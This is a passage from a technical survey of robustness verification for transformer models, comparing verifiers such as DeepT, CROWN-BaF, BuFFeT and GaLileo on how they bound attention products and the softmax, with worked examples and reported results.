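Each new error term needs a coefficient for every neuron it affects, and attention adds many such terms. With four heads and a sentence of 32 words, one layer has $4 \times 32 \times 32 = 4{,}096$ scores. Each score is a dot product of varying vectors, which adds at least one term, and its exponential adds at least one more. The verifier therefore has more than 8,000 new terms before it reaches the softmax division, the values or the feed-forward block. If the layer's output has 128 neurons per word, storing 8,000 coefficients for every neuron in the sentence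 takes about 130 megabytes, and each further layer adds more terms.

DeepT therefore merges noise terms. The number of $\phi$ terms is fixed by the input, so only the $e$ terms need pruning. The verifier keeps those with the largest coefficients. For each neuron it adds up the absolute values of the remaining coefficients and attaches the sum to a fresh noise term that no other neuron shares. Take two neurons

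$$x_1 = 2e_1 + 0.3e_2 - 0.1e_3, \qquad x_2 = e_1 + 0.3e_2 + 0.2e_3.$$

If the verifier keeps only $e_1$, $x_1$ and $x_2$ become $2e_1 + 0.4e_4$ and $e_1 + 0.5e_5$. Each neuron has the same range as before, $\pm 2.4$ and $\pm 1.5$. But the range of the difference $x_1 - x_2$ grows from $\pm 1.3$ to $\pm 1.9$, because the $0.3e_2$ that both neurons contained no longer cancels. The bounds are still sound but looser. Keeping more terms makes them more precise but uses more memory.

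Outside transformers, the technique is called order reduction. *CH-Zonotope*, a variant from *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (2021), stores the private terms as one number per neuron instead of a full matrix, and converts them into ordinary noise terms when an affine layer mixes the neurons.

DeepT has two versions, Fast and Precise, which multiply zonotopes differently. A product of two sums of noise terms contains squares and cross terms such as $e_1e_2$, which are not linear, so the verifier must replace them with a range. DeepT-Fast bounds the whole remainder at once using norms of the coefficients, while DeepT-Precise goes through the pairs of terms. For the product $(e_1+e_2)(e_1-e_2)$, the norms give the range $[-4,4]$, since each factor can reach 2 in absolute value. Multiplying out gives $e_1^2 - e_2^2$, because the cross terms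 cancel, and since each square lies in $[0,1]$, the range is only $[-1,1]$. But thousands of noise terms form millions of pairs, so the precise version needs far more time and memory. According to the README of the *DeepT* code, experiments that use only DeepT-Fast and CROWN-BaF run on a GPU with 11 GB of memory, while the full set needs 24 GB.

### Is DeepT tighter than linear bounds?

Bonaert and colleagues report that DeepT's average certified radii are 28 times larger than those of the previous state of the art. But Huang and colleagues write that DeepT does not outperform the backward bounds of Shi and colleagues, and that its advantage is efficiency. In the GaLileo paper, Zhang and colleagues describe DeepT as more precise than CROWN-BaF but slower.

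The GaLileo experiments provide numbers for both methods on Yelp classifiers of width 128. All the runs used a GeForce RTX 2080 Ti. That card has 11 GB of memory, so the DeepT runs were most likely DeepT-Fast. For one perturbed word and the $\ell_2$ norm, the average radii and the times to find them were:

| Encoder layers | CROWN-BaF: radius / time | DeepT: radius / time | DeepT ÷ CROWN-BaF (radius) |
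|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.137 / 5.6 s | 0.194 / 24.1 s | 1.4 |
| 6 | 0.0056 / 26.8 s | 0.088 / 48.4 s | 16 |

The ratios are approximate because the figures come from two separate experiments with small samples of sentences. But the choice of sentences is unlikely to explain a factor of 16. When Zhang and colleagues grouped test sentences by length, CROWN-BaF's best average radius on six-layer models was 0.010, about a ninth of DeepT's. DeepT certified a larger radius on a twelve-layer model (0.025) than CROWN-BaF did on a six-layer one.

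DeepT's advantage over CROWN-BaF thus depends heavily on depth. A factor of 28 is believable for deep networks but would be badly misleading for a three-layer network. The advantage also varies with the norm. On the six-layer model, the ratio was about 11 for $\ell_1$ and 19 for $\ell_\infty$.

Huang and colleagues did not run DeepT. Their remark appears in a review of related work, and their own experiments stop at three layers, partly because of limited GPU resources. They probably meant fully backward bounds rather than CROWN-BaF, because the procedure they describe substitutes all the way back to the input and has no forward pass through attention. Their results are weak evidence for this reading. On three-layer Yelp classifiers, their version of the bounds by Shi and colleagues certified an average $\ell_2$ radius of 0.130, whereas Shi and colleagues had reported 0.072 for CROWN-BaF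 on models of the same size. However, each group trained its own models and sampled different sentences.

On that reading the three accounts are compatible. Fully backward bounds are tight but need a lot of computation, while CROWN-BaF needs little but loses precision with depth. DeepT would then improve on the first only in computation and on the second only in precision. The ablation by Shi and colleagues may conflict with this reading, because CROWN-BaF was practically as tight there as the fully backward version. If those small models had only one layer, there is no conflict. If they had three, it is hard to see how DeepT could beat CROWN-BaF by 40% at that depth without also beating fully backward bounds. Running all three verifiers on the same six-layer model would resolve the question, provided the backward version fits into memory.

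Today, the choice of verifier is likely to depend mainly on memory. Fully backward bounds are a reasonable choice for a short sentence and a network of two or three layers. For deeper networks, DeepT did much better than CROWN-BaF in the GaLileo measurements, but took two to four times as long to run.

### General tools and faster hardware use

Shi and colleagues worked out their passes for one architecture. The open-source library auto_LiRPA automates linear bound propagation for any network that a user can write as a graph of supported operations. The user can choose forward bounds, backward bounds or a mixture. One mixture saves compute by using IBP for all the intermediate ranges and then running a single backward pass from the output. This is risky on a normally trained transformer because the IBP ranges are extremely wide, and the lines and planes that enclose each nonlinear operation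 get looser as the ranges widen.

A verifier can also compute the same bounds faster. In *Faith*, Feng, Tang and colleagues (2022) measured how long each operation takes in a PyTorch implementation of the verifier by Shi and colleagues. Dot products between varying vectors took about 45% of the total time. Element-wise functions such as ReLU and tanh, which take almost no time when a transformer runs normally, also took a large share, because the verifier has to compute a range for each neuron before it can choose the bounding lines.

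Much of the waste came from moving data. To apply the sign rule, the standard implementation splits each weight matrix into full-size positive and negative parts, each about half zeros, and reads both from memory for the lower and the upper bounds. Faith reads the original matrix once and separates the signs only in the GPU's registers, the small, fast memory next to the arithmetic units. It also computes the lower and upper bounds together, since both need the same inputs.

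These changes made verification 2.1 to 3.4 times faster, with an average of 2.6, and left the bounds unchanged. Individual operations gained much more, about 26 times for dot products and 140 times for ReLU, so the remaining operations presumably limit the total. Two general-purpose compilers for neural networks, TVM and Ansor, turned out far slower than plain PyTorch on this task. On SST sentences and an A100 GPU, the average times per sentence in seconds were:

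| Encoder layers | PyTorch | Faith | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 | 4.0 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 18 | 7.2 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 25 | 7.8 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 28 | 10.9 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 31 | 12.6 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 37 | 15.4 | 2.4 |

Feng and colleagues consider this fast enough for practical use, but the models had an embedding size of only 128, and an ordinary transformer classifies a sentence in milliseconds.

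## How are products of queries, keys and values bounded?

Attention multiplies one perturbed quantity by another in two places. The score between two positions is a sum over the coordinates of a query and a key, and each coordinate of the output is a sum over positions of an attention weight times a value:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\sum_{m=1}^{d_k} q_{im}k_{jm}, \qquad z_{im} = \sum_{j=1}^{n} a_{ij}v_{jm}.$$

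Every term in both sums is a product $xy$, so a verifier needs only one rule for bounding products. Shi and colleagues also use this rule for the division in softmax. Ataei proved that the product makes exact verification of attention NP-hard, so a fast rule has to give somewhat loose bounds.

### Four planes around a product

Suppose the verifier has already established that $x$ lies in $[l_x, u_x]$ and $y$ in $[l_y, u_y]$. Then $x - l_x$ and $y - l_y$ are never negative, and neither is their product. Multiplying out $(x-l_x)(y-l_y) \ge 0$ gives a plane that lies below $xy$ on the whole rectangle. The other three corners give one plane each in the same way:

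$$\begin{aligned}
L_1 &= l_y x + l_x y - l_x l_y, & \qquad L_2 &= u_y x + u_x y - u_x u_y,\\
U_1 &= u_y x + l_x y - l_x u_y, & U_2 &= l_y x + u_x y - u_x l_y.
\end{aligned}$$

$L_1$ and $L_2$ are lower bounds, and $U_1$ and $U_2$ are upper bounds. These four bounds are known in optimisation as the McCormick inequalities. CROWN-BaF uses $L_1$ and $U_1$ for every product.

Take $x$ in $[1,3]$ and $y$ in $[-1,2]$. The planes are

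$$L_1 = -x+y+1, \quad L_2 = 2x+3y-6, \quad U_1 = 2x+y-2, \quad U_2 = -x+3y+3.$$

At the centre of the rectangle, $x = 2$ and $y = 0.5$, so the product is 1. Both lower planes give $-0.5$ there and both upper planes give 2.5, so each bound is off by 1.5, the product of the half-widths, $1 \times 1.5$. The lower planes can differ away from the centre. At the corner $(3,2)$, the product is 6, and $L_2$ gives 6 but $L_1$ gives 0. At the opposite corner, $(1,-1)$, $L_1$ is exact and $L_2$ is too low by 6.

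These slacks add up over a dot product. The models of Shi and colleagues have 64 coordinates per head. If every coordinate of a query and a key can move by 0.1 in either direction, the slack at the centre is $64 \times 0.01 / \sqrt{64} = 0.08$. If they can move by 0.5, the slack is 2, which becomes a factor of about 7.4 when the softmax exponentiates the score. Half-widths five times larger thus make the slack 25 times larger, so loose bounds from earlier layers have a disproportionate effect. In the output sum, the slack grows with the number of words rather than the number of coordinates. With 32 words, weights that can move by 0.05 and values that can move by 0.5, it reaches 0.8 per coordinate.

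### The average gap is the wrong target

Shi and colleagues chose their planes to minimise the average gap between the plane and the product over the rectangle. A plane's average over a rectangle equals its value at the centre, which is also the average of its values at any two opposite corners. A valid lower plane can't exceed the product at the corners $(u_x, l_y)$ and $(l_x, u_y)$. In the example, the products there are $-3$ and 2, so no lower plane can be higher than $-0.5$ at the centre. $L_1$, $L_2$ and any weighted average of the two reach this limit, so they all minimise the average gap.

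But a small average gap doesn't guarantee a certificate. Huang and colleagues point out that success depends on the gap at the one input where the margin is smallest, after the bounds have passed through all the layers. Two made-up margins on the same rectangle show how much this can matter. In each row, the verifier replaces $xy$ by a lower plane and then minimises over the rectangle:

| Margin | True minimum | Using $L_1$ | Using $L_2$ | Using their average |
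|---|---|---|---|---|
| $xy + x - y$ | 1 | 1 | −5 | −2 |
| $xy - 2x - 3y + 7$ | 1 | −5 | 1 | −2 |

All three planes have the same average gap, but $L_1$ certifies only the first margin, $L_2$ certifies only the second, and their average certifies neither. A verifier with a fixed rule for choosing the plane would fail to certify at least one of the margins, even though both hold. Nobody knows the worst input in advance, so Huang and colleagues tune the planes for each verification problem.

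### Planes that gradient descent can tilt

Huang and colleagues tried two families of adjustable planes. One starts from a curved bound. With midpoints $m_x, m_y$ and half-widths $h_x, h_y$, they use the quadratic function

$$Q(x,y) = xy + \frac{h_y}{2h_x}(x-m_x)^2 + \frac{h_x}{2h_y}(y-m_y)^2 - h_xh_y.$$

Each squared term is at most $h_xh_y/2$ on the rectangle, so $Q$ never exceeds $xy$. Its average gap is $\tfrac23 h_xh_y$, the smallest possible for a convex quadratic lower bound. In the example this is 1, compared with 1.5 for the planes. Linear bound propagation can't use a curved bound directly, but $Q$ is convex, so any plane that touches it from below is also a valid lower bound. The tangent plane at a point $(x_0,y_0)$ is

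$$Q(x_0,y_0) + \Big(y_0 + \tfrac{h_y}{h_x}(x_0-m_x)\Big)(x-x_0) + \Big(x_0 + \tfrac{h_x}{h_y}(y_0-m_y)\Big)(y-y_0),$$

and moving the point $(x_0,y_0)$ tilts the plane. A concave quadratic gives upper planes in the same way.

The other family simply mixes the existing planes:

$$L_\alpha = (1-\alpha)L_1 + \alpha L_2, \qquad U_{\alpha'} = (1-\alpha')U_1 + \alpha' U_2, \qquad 0 \le \alpha, \alpha' \le 1.$$

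Huang and colleagues let the parameter run from −1 to 1, but the planes are the same.

Interpolation is the better choice because a tangent plane with the same slopes as $L_\alpha$ lies below it by $\tfrac12(2\alpha-1)^2h_xh_y$. The two agree only at $\alpha = \tfrac12$. In the example, the tangent plane with the slopes of $L_1$ is $-x+y+0.25$, which is 0.75 lower than $L_1$. The tangent family therefore does not contain the planes of Shi and colleagues, and tuning within it can give a worse bound than using those planes untuned.

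To tune the planes, the verifier runs an ordinary backward pass to get a lower bound on the margin as a function of all the parameters. This function is differentiable, so gradient descent can raise it. A sigmoid keeps each parameter in its permitted range. For interpolation, the search starts close to $L_1$ and $U_1$. Every setting tried gives valid planes, so the verifier can stop as soon as the bound is positive. It can also tune the planes to narrow the ranges of intermediate neurons, which are used to bound later layers.

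The experiment followed the set-up of Shi and colleagues, with one perturbed word at a time in 20 test sentences per dataset. This gave 60 pairs of a sentence and a position for Yelp and 50 for SST. The average certified $\ell_2$ radii were:

| Dataset, layers | Fixed planes | Tangents | Interpolation | Gain from interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 | 0.3065 | 0.3179 | 0.3232 | 5.4% |
| Yelp, 2 | 0.2109 | 0.2108 | 0.2213 | 4.9% |
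| Yelp, 3 | 0.1300 | 0.1356 | 0.1415 | 8.8% |
| SST, 1 | 0.4657 | 0.4306 | 0.4680 | 0.5% |
| SST, 2 | 0.3291 | 0.3351 | 0.3362 | 2.2% |
| SST, 3 | 0.2706 | 0.2728 | 0.2786 | 3.0% |

On the three-layer Yelp model, interpolation gave the largest radius on 58 of the 60 pairs and tangents on the other two. Tangents did worse than fixed planes on the one-layer SST model, as the algebra suggests they can. Interpolation includes the fixed planes, so in theory it should always do at least as well, but the optimisation problem is not convex and gradient descent sometimes misses the best setting. In the $\ell_1$ norm on one-layer SST, the fixed planes gave the largest radius on 22 pairs and interpolation on 21.

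Across their experiments, Huang and colleagues report an improvement over the fixed planes in more than 85% of cases. In their introduction, they make the stronger claim that their method verifies 85% of the instances that existing methods cannot. The radius comparison supports only the weaker claim.

The extra precision takes time. On three-layer networks, one verification query at a fixed radius took up to 100 seconds, compared with at most 21 for the fixed planes. This is partly because there are so many products. For a 32-word sentence and four heads with 64 coordinates each, one layer has 262,144 products in the scores and the same number in the outputs. If each product has its own lower and upper parameter, gradient descent has to adjust about a million parameters per layer.

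### The same planes, by way of a ReLU

Liu and colleagues derive the interpolated planes differently. They observe that the larger of $L_1$ and $L_2$ at each point is also a valid lower bound, so a verifier doesn't have to choose between them. In the example, $\max(L_1,L_2)$ is exact at all four corners. But it has a crease where the planes cross, and carrying two pieces per product through the network would produce far too many cases.

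Their method, BuFFeT, rewrites the maximum and the minimum with a ReLU:

$$\max(L_1,L_2) = L_1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(L_2-L_1), \qquad \min(U_1,U_2) = U_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(U_1-U_2).$$

Verifiers have well-developed ways of handling ReLUs. To keep the lower bound valid, the verifier may replace the ReLU by anything smaller, and the line $\alpha t$ with $0 \le \alpha \le 1$ never exceeds $\mathrm{ReLU}(t)$. Substituting it gives

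$$L_1 + \alpha(L_2-L_1) = (1-\alpha)L_1 + \alpha L_2,$$

which is exactly $L_\alpha$. The same replacement in the upper bound gives the interpolated upper planes. With $\alpha = 0$ the result is the rule of Shi and colleagues, and with $\alpha = 1$ it is the opposite pair of planes. The ReLU therefore adds no new planes, but it does make existing methods for choosing ReLU slopes available for attention.

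Liu and colleagues adapted two such methods. The one that needs less computation, r-BuFFeT, uses the range $[l,u]$ of the ReLU's input to pick $\alpha = 0$ if $|l| > |u|$ and $\alpha = 1$ if $|u| > |l|$, because this leaves a smaller area between the line and the ReLU. But if the verifier uses the same intervals to build the planes and to apply the rule, $|l|$ and $|u|$ are always equal, so the rule can't determine $\alpha$. In the running example, $L_2 - L_1 = 3x + 2y - 7$ ranges from −6 to 6 on the rectangle. The experiments still measured differences, which presumably come from ranges computed in some other way or from how the code breaks ties.

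The more compute-intensive version, o-BuFFeT, treats every $\alpha$ as a variable and uses the optimiser Adam to minimise $\log(1+e^{-M})$, where $M$ is the certified lower bound on the margin. It stops once $M$ is positive. In one run on a Yelp sentence, starting from random slopes, $M$ passed zero after about 100 steps and exceeded the bound from the fixed planes only after about 600. In another run, the fixed planes failed to give a positive bound, and o-BuFFeT succeeded after about 800 steps. Liu and colleagues suggest starting from the fixed planes in future, as Huang and colleagues do for interpolation.

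Their main test covered ten models and 1,400 verification tasks with one perturbed word and the $\ell_1$ norm. The models had one, two, three or six layers, or were versions of TinyBERT, a compressed BERT with four layers. With one layer, all the methods certified similar radii on SST. With six layers, the radius was up to 1.8 times as large with r-BuFFeT and up to 3.6 times as large with o-BuFFeT as with CROWN-BaF. On TinyBERT the largest improvement was about 2.7 times. r-BuFFeT fell below the baseline in a few cases and o-BuFFeT in one. The average times on SST, in seconds, were:

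| Model | CROWN-BaF | r-BuFFeT | o-BuFFeT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.06 | 0.09 | 5.8 |
| 3 layers | 1.05 | 1.76 | 102 |
| 6 layers | 11.4 | 12.6 | 974 |
| TinyBERT | 4.3 | 5.3 | 281 |

The factor of 3.6 is hard to compare with the 8.8% gain reported by Huang and colleagues, even though both groups tune the same planes. The factor of 3.6 is the best case on a six-layer network, whereas 8.8% is an average on a three-layer one, and Huang and colleagues found that tuning helps more in deeper networks. The baselines also differ. CROWN-BaF loses precision in its forward passes through attention, which may leave more room for improvement.

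Liu and colleagues found a more modest gain in a smaller test. At a fixed radius on the three-layer SST model, o-BuFFeT raised the certified margin by only 0.46% on average. Tighter softmax bounds raised it by 1.18%, and the two together by 1.61%. The choice of radius may be part of the reason, because if the radius is small, the certified margin is already close to the margin on the clean input and can't grow much. Still, the result suggests that the products are not the only important source of looseness in attention.

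### Multiplying zonotopes

DeepT, the verifier of Bonaert and colleagues, has to multiply two expressions in shared noise terms. If $x = c_x + g_x^\top e$ and $y = c_y + g_y^\top e$, then

$$xy = c_xc_y + (c_x g_y + c_y g_x)^\top e + (g_x^\top e)(g_y^\top e).$$

A zonotope represents the constant and the linear part exactly, so only the last term needs a range. The noise terms for $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ balls enter the formula in the same way.

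In the running example, let $x = 2 + e_1$ and $y = 0.5 + 1.5e_2$. Their product is

$$xy = 1 + 0.5e_1 + 3e_2 + 1.5e_1e_2.$$

Since $e_1e_2$ lies in $[-1,1]$, the verifier can replace $1.5e_1e_2$ with $1.5e_3$, where $e_3$ is a new noise term. This encloses the product between two parallel planes, as Du and colleagues do for functions of several variables in recurrent networks. One plane lies halfway between $L_1$ and $L_2$, and the other lies halfway between $U_1$ and $U_2$. So the zonotope also achieves the smallest average gap, but its planes have a fixed tilt.

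For a single product, a norm bound like the one in DeepT-Fast gives

$$|(g_x^\top e)(g_y^\top e)| \le \|g_x\|_1\,\|g_y\|_1,$$

which is again the product of the half-widths. The term-by-term method of DeepT-Precise can do better if both factors contain the same noise. Suppose $y$ depends on $e_1$ instead of $e_2$, so that $y = 0.5 + 1.5e_1$. The remainder is then $1.5e_1^2$. The norm bound still gives $[-1.5, 1.5]$, but a square is never negative, so the term-by-term range is $[0, 1.5]$, half as wide.

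Winninger, Urban and Wei, in *Scaling Hybrid Constrained Zonotopes with Optimisation*, propose a richer shape for the same purpose. A hybrid constrained zonotope adds linear equations between the noise terms and restricts some of them to the values −1 and 1. It can therefore represent sets with corners and gaps, and handle a ReLU exactly. But finding the range of a single neuron then requires mixed-integer programming, which takes exponential time in the worst case. The paper instead uses a dual problem in which every choice of multipliers gives a valid bound, and an optimiser to search for multipliers that make the bound tight.

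Winninger and colleagues' dot product rule keeps the linear part and the equations of both factors and encloses the remainder in a range, as DeepT does. However, the printed formula for this range is flawed because it multiplies the two lower deviations from the centre and the two upper ones, but never a lower by an upper. This works if both factors vary equally far in each direction, but the added equations can make their ranges lopsided. If both can deviate by −1 to 3, the remainder can be as low as −3, while the formula gives a lower bound of −1. The rule therefore needs a correction before anyone can rely on its certificates. Winninger and colleagues report no experiments and warn that the method may be far too loose for language models in its current form.

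### When query and key depend on the same word

When only one word is altered, the two factors of a score usually depend on the same perturbation. In the first layer, only the altered word's query and key vary. Its scores with other words multiply a varying vector by a constant one, so they are linear and the planes are exact. Only its score with itself is difficult, because both vectors vary. From the second layer on, every query and key depends on the altered word.

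Linear bounds capture part of this dependence. The verifier replaces a product with a plane, then substitutes the expressions for the query and the key, whose linear terms can cancel or combine. But the plane must be a valid bound on the whole rectangle, including combinations of query and key that no input produces. The table compares the ranges for three small products. The entries labelled "Planes" use the best tilt for each end of the range.

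| Query and key | True range | Intervals | Planes | Zonotope, norm bound | Zonotope, term by term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2+e_1$ and $0.5+1.5e_2$ | [−3, 6] | [−3, 6] | [−3, 6] | [−4, 6] | [−4, 6] |
| $2+e_1$ and $0.5+1.5e_1$ | [−1, 6] | [−3, 6] | [−1, 6] | [−4, 6] | [−2.5, 6] |
| $e_1$ and $e_1$ | [0, 1] | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] | [0, 1] |

In the second row, planes give the exact range because the verifier can choose $L_1$ for the lower end. A zonotope gives a wider range because it can't tilt its planes. In the third row, the product is a square, so it can't be negative. No lower plane can prove this, because it can't exceed −1 at the corner where the query is 1 and the key is −1. Tuning still helps, since $L_1$ and $L_2$ each give a minimum of −3 and the plane halfway between them gives −1. Only the term-by-term product reaches the true minimum of 0.

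Neither Huang and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues ran DeepT, so their experiments don't show which of these advantages matters more in a trained network. The term-by-term method probably compares better on dot products with many coordinates than the table suggests, because errors in different coordinates can cancel. For example, the dot product of a query $(e_1, e_1)$ and a key $(e_1, -e_1)$ is $e_1^2 - e_1^2 = 0$ for every input. A zonotope that collects the terms of the whole sum before bounding them gets exactly 0, whereas planes that enclose each coordinate's product separately give $[-2,2]$ at best.

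## How is the softmax bounded, and what does its sum-to-one rule add?

After bounding the attention scores, a verifier must bound the weights that the softmax computes from them. Each weight depends on all the scores for the same query, and the weights for one query sum to one. If the verifier doesn't use these two facts, its bounds are looser than necessary.

Take one query with three keys, and suppose that each score can lie anywhere in $[-0.5, 0.5]$. A weight is smallest when its own score is $-0.5$ and the other two are $0.5$, and largest in the opposite case. It therefore lies between

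$$\frac{e^{-0.5}}{e^{-0.5}+2e^{0.5}} \approx 0.155 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{e^{0.5}}{e^{0.5}+2e^{-0.5}} \approx 0.576.$$

If all three values equal 10, the attention output is exactly 10 for any scores, because it is a weighted average of the values. But a verifier that keeps a separate interval for each weight bounds the output only between 4.7 and 17.3, because it allows all three weights to be 0.155 at once, or all three to be 0.576.

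### Exponential, sum, reciprocal, product

CROWN-BaF bounds the softmax as a chain of these four operations. With plain intervals, the example gives:

| Step | Range |
|---|---|
| Exponential of one score | [0.607, 1.649] |
| Sum of three exponentials | [1.820, 4.946] |
| Reciprocal of the sum | [0.202, 0.550] |
| Product, i.e. the weight | [0.123, 0.906] |
| True range of the weight | [0.155, 0.576] |

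Most of the looseness comes from the last step, which computes the upper bound, 0.906, by multiplying the largest numerator by the reciprocal of the smallest denominator. These two extremes can't occur together, because the numerator is also one of the terms in the denominator.

Linear bounds preserve part of this connection, but each curved step adds its own error. When all the scores are zero, each exponential is 1, while the chord above it is at 1.128. These errors add up in the denominator, whose upper bound is 3.38 instead of 3. At 3, the reciprocal is 0.333, but the chord over the sum's range is at 0.418. The verifier then bounds the product between planes, which are off by another 0.09 at the centre of the rectangle.

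### Two remedies in DeepT

DeepT, the zonotope verifier of Bonaert and colleagues, avoids the last product by dividing the numerator and the denominator by the numerator:

$$a_1 = \frac{1}{1 + e^{s_2-s_1} + e^{s_3-s_1}}.$$

In the example, both differences lie in $[-1, 1]$, and intervals now give exactly $[0.155, 0.576]$. The rewriting helps even more when the scores move together. If all three scores equal $0.5e_1$, with the same noise term $e_1$, a zonotope subtracts them exactly, so both differences are zero and the weight is exactly one third.

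If the scores vary independently, their differences have twice the range of the scores, which makes the exponentials harder to bound tightly. At zero, the chord over $[-1,1]$ lies 0.54 above the exponential, compared with 0.13 for the chord over $[-0.5,0.5]$. So the new form removes the error from bounding the product but can increase the errors in earlier steps.

DeepT also computes each weight with its own approximation errors, so the resulting expressions for the weights no longer sum to exactly one. Its second remedy is to impose this equation on the zonotope. For example, suppose the expressions for all the weights add up to

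$$1 + 0.06e_1 + 0.02e_2 + 0.01e_3.$$

The true sum is 1, so the noise terms must satisfy $0.06e_1 = -0.02e_2 - 0.01e_3$. The right-hand side is at most 0.03 in absolute value, which restricts $e_1$ to $[-0.5, 0.5]$. The verifier can therefore replace $e_1$ with half of a new noise term that ranges over $[-1,1]$. This halves the coefficient in every expression that contained $e_1$, which can include the expressions for other neurons as well as those for the weights. The verifier can also use the equation to eliminate a noise term by writing it in terms of the others.

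*STR-Cert* adapts the idea to linear bounds by replacing one weight $a_k$ with $1 - \sum_{j\neq k} a_j$. If all three values are 10, the output becomes $10a_1 + 10a_2 + 10(1-a_1-a_2)$, so the weights cancel and the bound is exact.

The verifier discards the bounds of the weight it replaces. If it replaces $a_3$ in the example, the bounds on the other two weights imply only that $a_3$ lies between $-0.152$ and $0.689$. The width of this implied range is the sum of the widths of the other weights' ranges. *STR-Cert* therefore replaces the weight whose range is widest, which makes the implied range as narrow as possible.

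This rule doesn't depend on what the network does with the weights. Suppose the margin depends on them through $-a_1 + 2a_3$, with coefficients $(-1, 0, 2)$. All three weights have the same range, so the rule ranks them equally. But with numerical ranges only, replacing $a_1$ gives a lower bound of $-0.379$, replacing $a_2$ gives $-0.265$ and replacing $a_3$ gives $-0.881$.

Separate intervals without the sum-to-one rule also give $-0.265$, so the rule adds nothing for these coefficients. If we add 10 to each coefficient, the true result rises by exactly 10. Separate intervals then give only 4.8, while using the rule preserves the shift and gives 9.735. The rule is therefore most useful when the coefficients have a large common part.

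Bonaert and colleagues report a factor of 28, but it compares DeepT as a whole with its predecessor and so does not isolate the effect of the sum-to-one equation. *STR-Cert* tested its version of the equation separately. On small networks with a softmax of 2 to 30 inputs and 1,000 random models per size, this refinement made the output bounds considerably tighter at every size. On text-recognition models, it raised the certified share on all six datasets for both architectures that contain a softmax, and it never lowered this share in the experiments.

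### Convex and concave bounds

Every approximation in the four-step method is linear, and the errors compound from one step to the next. In *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023) instead look for a lower bound that is a convex function of the scores and an upper bound that is concave. Convex optimisation can use these bounds directly, and a verifier that needs linear bounds can take tangent planes at the end, as Huang and colleagues do for products.

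Their first pair of bounds uses the same exponentials and reciprocal as before but replaces a function by a line only where convexity requires it. The second pair is based on the logarithm of the weight,

$$\log a_1 = s_1 - \log\sum_j e^{s_j}.$$

The last term is the log-sum-exp function, which is convex, so $\log a_1$ is concave. Let $\underline a$ and $\overline a$ be the smallest and largest possible weight, 0.155 and 0.576 in the example. Over this range, a chord bounds the exponential that turns $\log a_1$ back into $a_1$, which gives the concave upper bound

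$$a_1 \le \underline a + (\overline a - \underline a)\,\frac{\log a_1 - \log \underline a}{\log \overline a - \log \underline a}.$$

The lower bound keeps the numerator $e^{s_1}$ and replaces each exponential in the denominator with its chord. A variant, LSE*, first subtracts the score with the highest midpoint from all the scores, which works better when one weight dominates.

Here are the bounds on one weight in the running example when all three scores are zero and the true weight is 0.333:

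| Method | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.155 | 0.576 |
| Linear at each step | 0.227 | 0.689 |
| Exponential and reciprocal, curved | 0.245 | 0.463 |
| Log-sum-exp | 0.296 | 0.400 |

The step-by-step linear upper bound is looser at this point than the constant 0.576. Wei and colleagues found the same problem in a larger synthetic test of 100 score boxes, with 1,000 inputs sampled from each. When the weights tended to be small, the linear upper bound's average gap was at least ten times the constant's. The log-sum-exp bound's gap was roughly half that of the curved exponential-reciprocal bound. Wei and colleagues prove that the log-sum-exp upper bound is never looser than the exponential-reciprocal one, but their proof for the lower bounds covers only two keys. With more keys, the exponential-reciprocal lower bound is occasionally tighter.

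They then put tangent planes to these bounds into a CROWN-type verifier and tested it on the first 500 MNIST images. The three networks contained self-attention and had been trained on adversarial examples. If every pixel could change by 5/256 of its full range, the certified shares were:

| Network (clean accuracy) | Linear at each step | Exponential-reciprocal | Log-sum-exp | LSE* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
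| Small (89.2%) | 67.8% | 79.2% | 73.8% | 81.2% |
| Medium (98.2%) | 30.0% | 62.4% | 69.2% | 71.6% |
| Big (99%) | 13.0% | 29.4% | 29.6% | 41.2% |

No single bound was best for every image. Over all three networks and three perturbation sizes, LSE* certified 2,572 of 4,500 cases, and at least one of the four methods certified 2,628. Because all four bounds are sound, a verifier can run several and accept a certificate from any of them.

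The gain was much smaller on text. For a transformer trained on SST-2 with 74% accuracy, all four methods certified 68.8% of sentences at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.02. At 0.16, the share ranged from 26.4% for the linear bounds to 28.2% for log-sum-exp. The gain was probably small because other operations in this model caused most of the looseness, but the experiment does not separate their effects from the softmax's.

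Wei and colleagues also used the curved bounds without tangent planes, in a problem where the softmax is the last step. They trained groups of five networks whose averaged probabilities express how certain a prediction is. They then bounded how high the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability, averaged over 100 images, can rise under perturbation. On MNIST it was 0.105 without perturbation. For changes of up to 4/256 per pixel, the linear bounds guaranteed that it stays below 0.726, and the log-sum-exp bounds lowered this limit to 0.690. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, combining the exponential-reciprocal lower bound with the log-sum-exp upper bound gave the best limit, 2.940, compared with 3.087 for the linear bounds. The curved bounds took about 92 seconds per MNIST image instead of 11, with a general-purpose solver that had not been adapted to the problem.

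### One plane for the whole softmax

GaLileo, the verifier of Zhang and colleagues, bounds the weight directly by planes in all $n$ scores, without the decomposition. A weight rises with its own score and falls with every other score. Flipping the signs of the other scores therefore gives a function $f$ that increases in each of its inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$. Its minimum over the box is at the lowest corner, $l$, and its maximum is at the highest corner, $u$.

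The lower plane passes through $f(l)$ and the upper plane through $f(u)$. To find the slope in direction $j$, the method varies only $x_j$ and fixes the other inputs at the same corner. It takes the smaller of the derivative at that corner and the average slope across the interval. This requires only $2n$ cases, whereas a naive approach that distinguishes three shapes per input would require up to $3^n$.

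But the formulas as printed are not sound. In the running example, the upper plane is 0.576 at the corner where the weight is highest, and its slopes are 0.243, 0.122 and 0.122. At the corner where the weight is lowest, the plane falls to 0.089, which is below the true weight of 0.155. The formula adds up the drops that the three inputs cause separately, but together they lower the weight by less than that sum. The lower plane can fail too. With two keys whose scores lie in $[0.5, 1.5]$ and $[-1.5, -0.5]$, it gives a lower bound of 1.03 on the first weight at the corner where that weight is highest, although the weight there is 0.95 and cannot exceed 1 anywhere.

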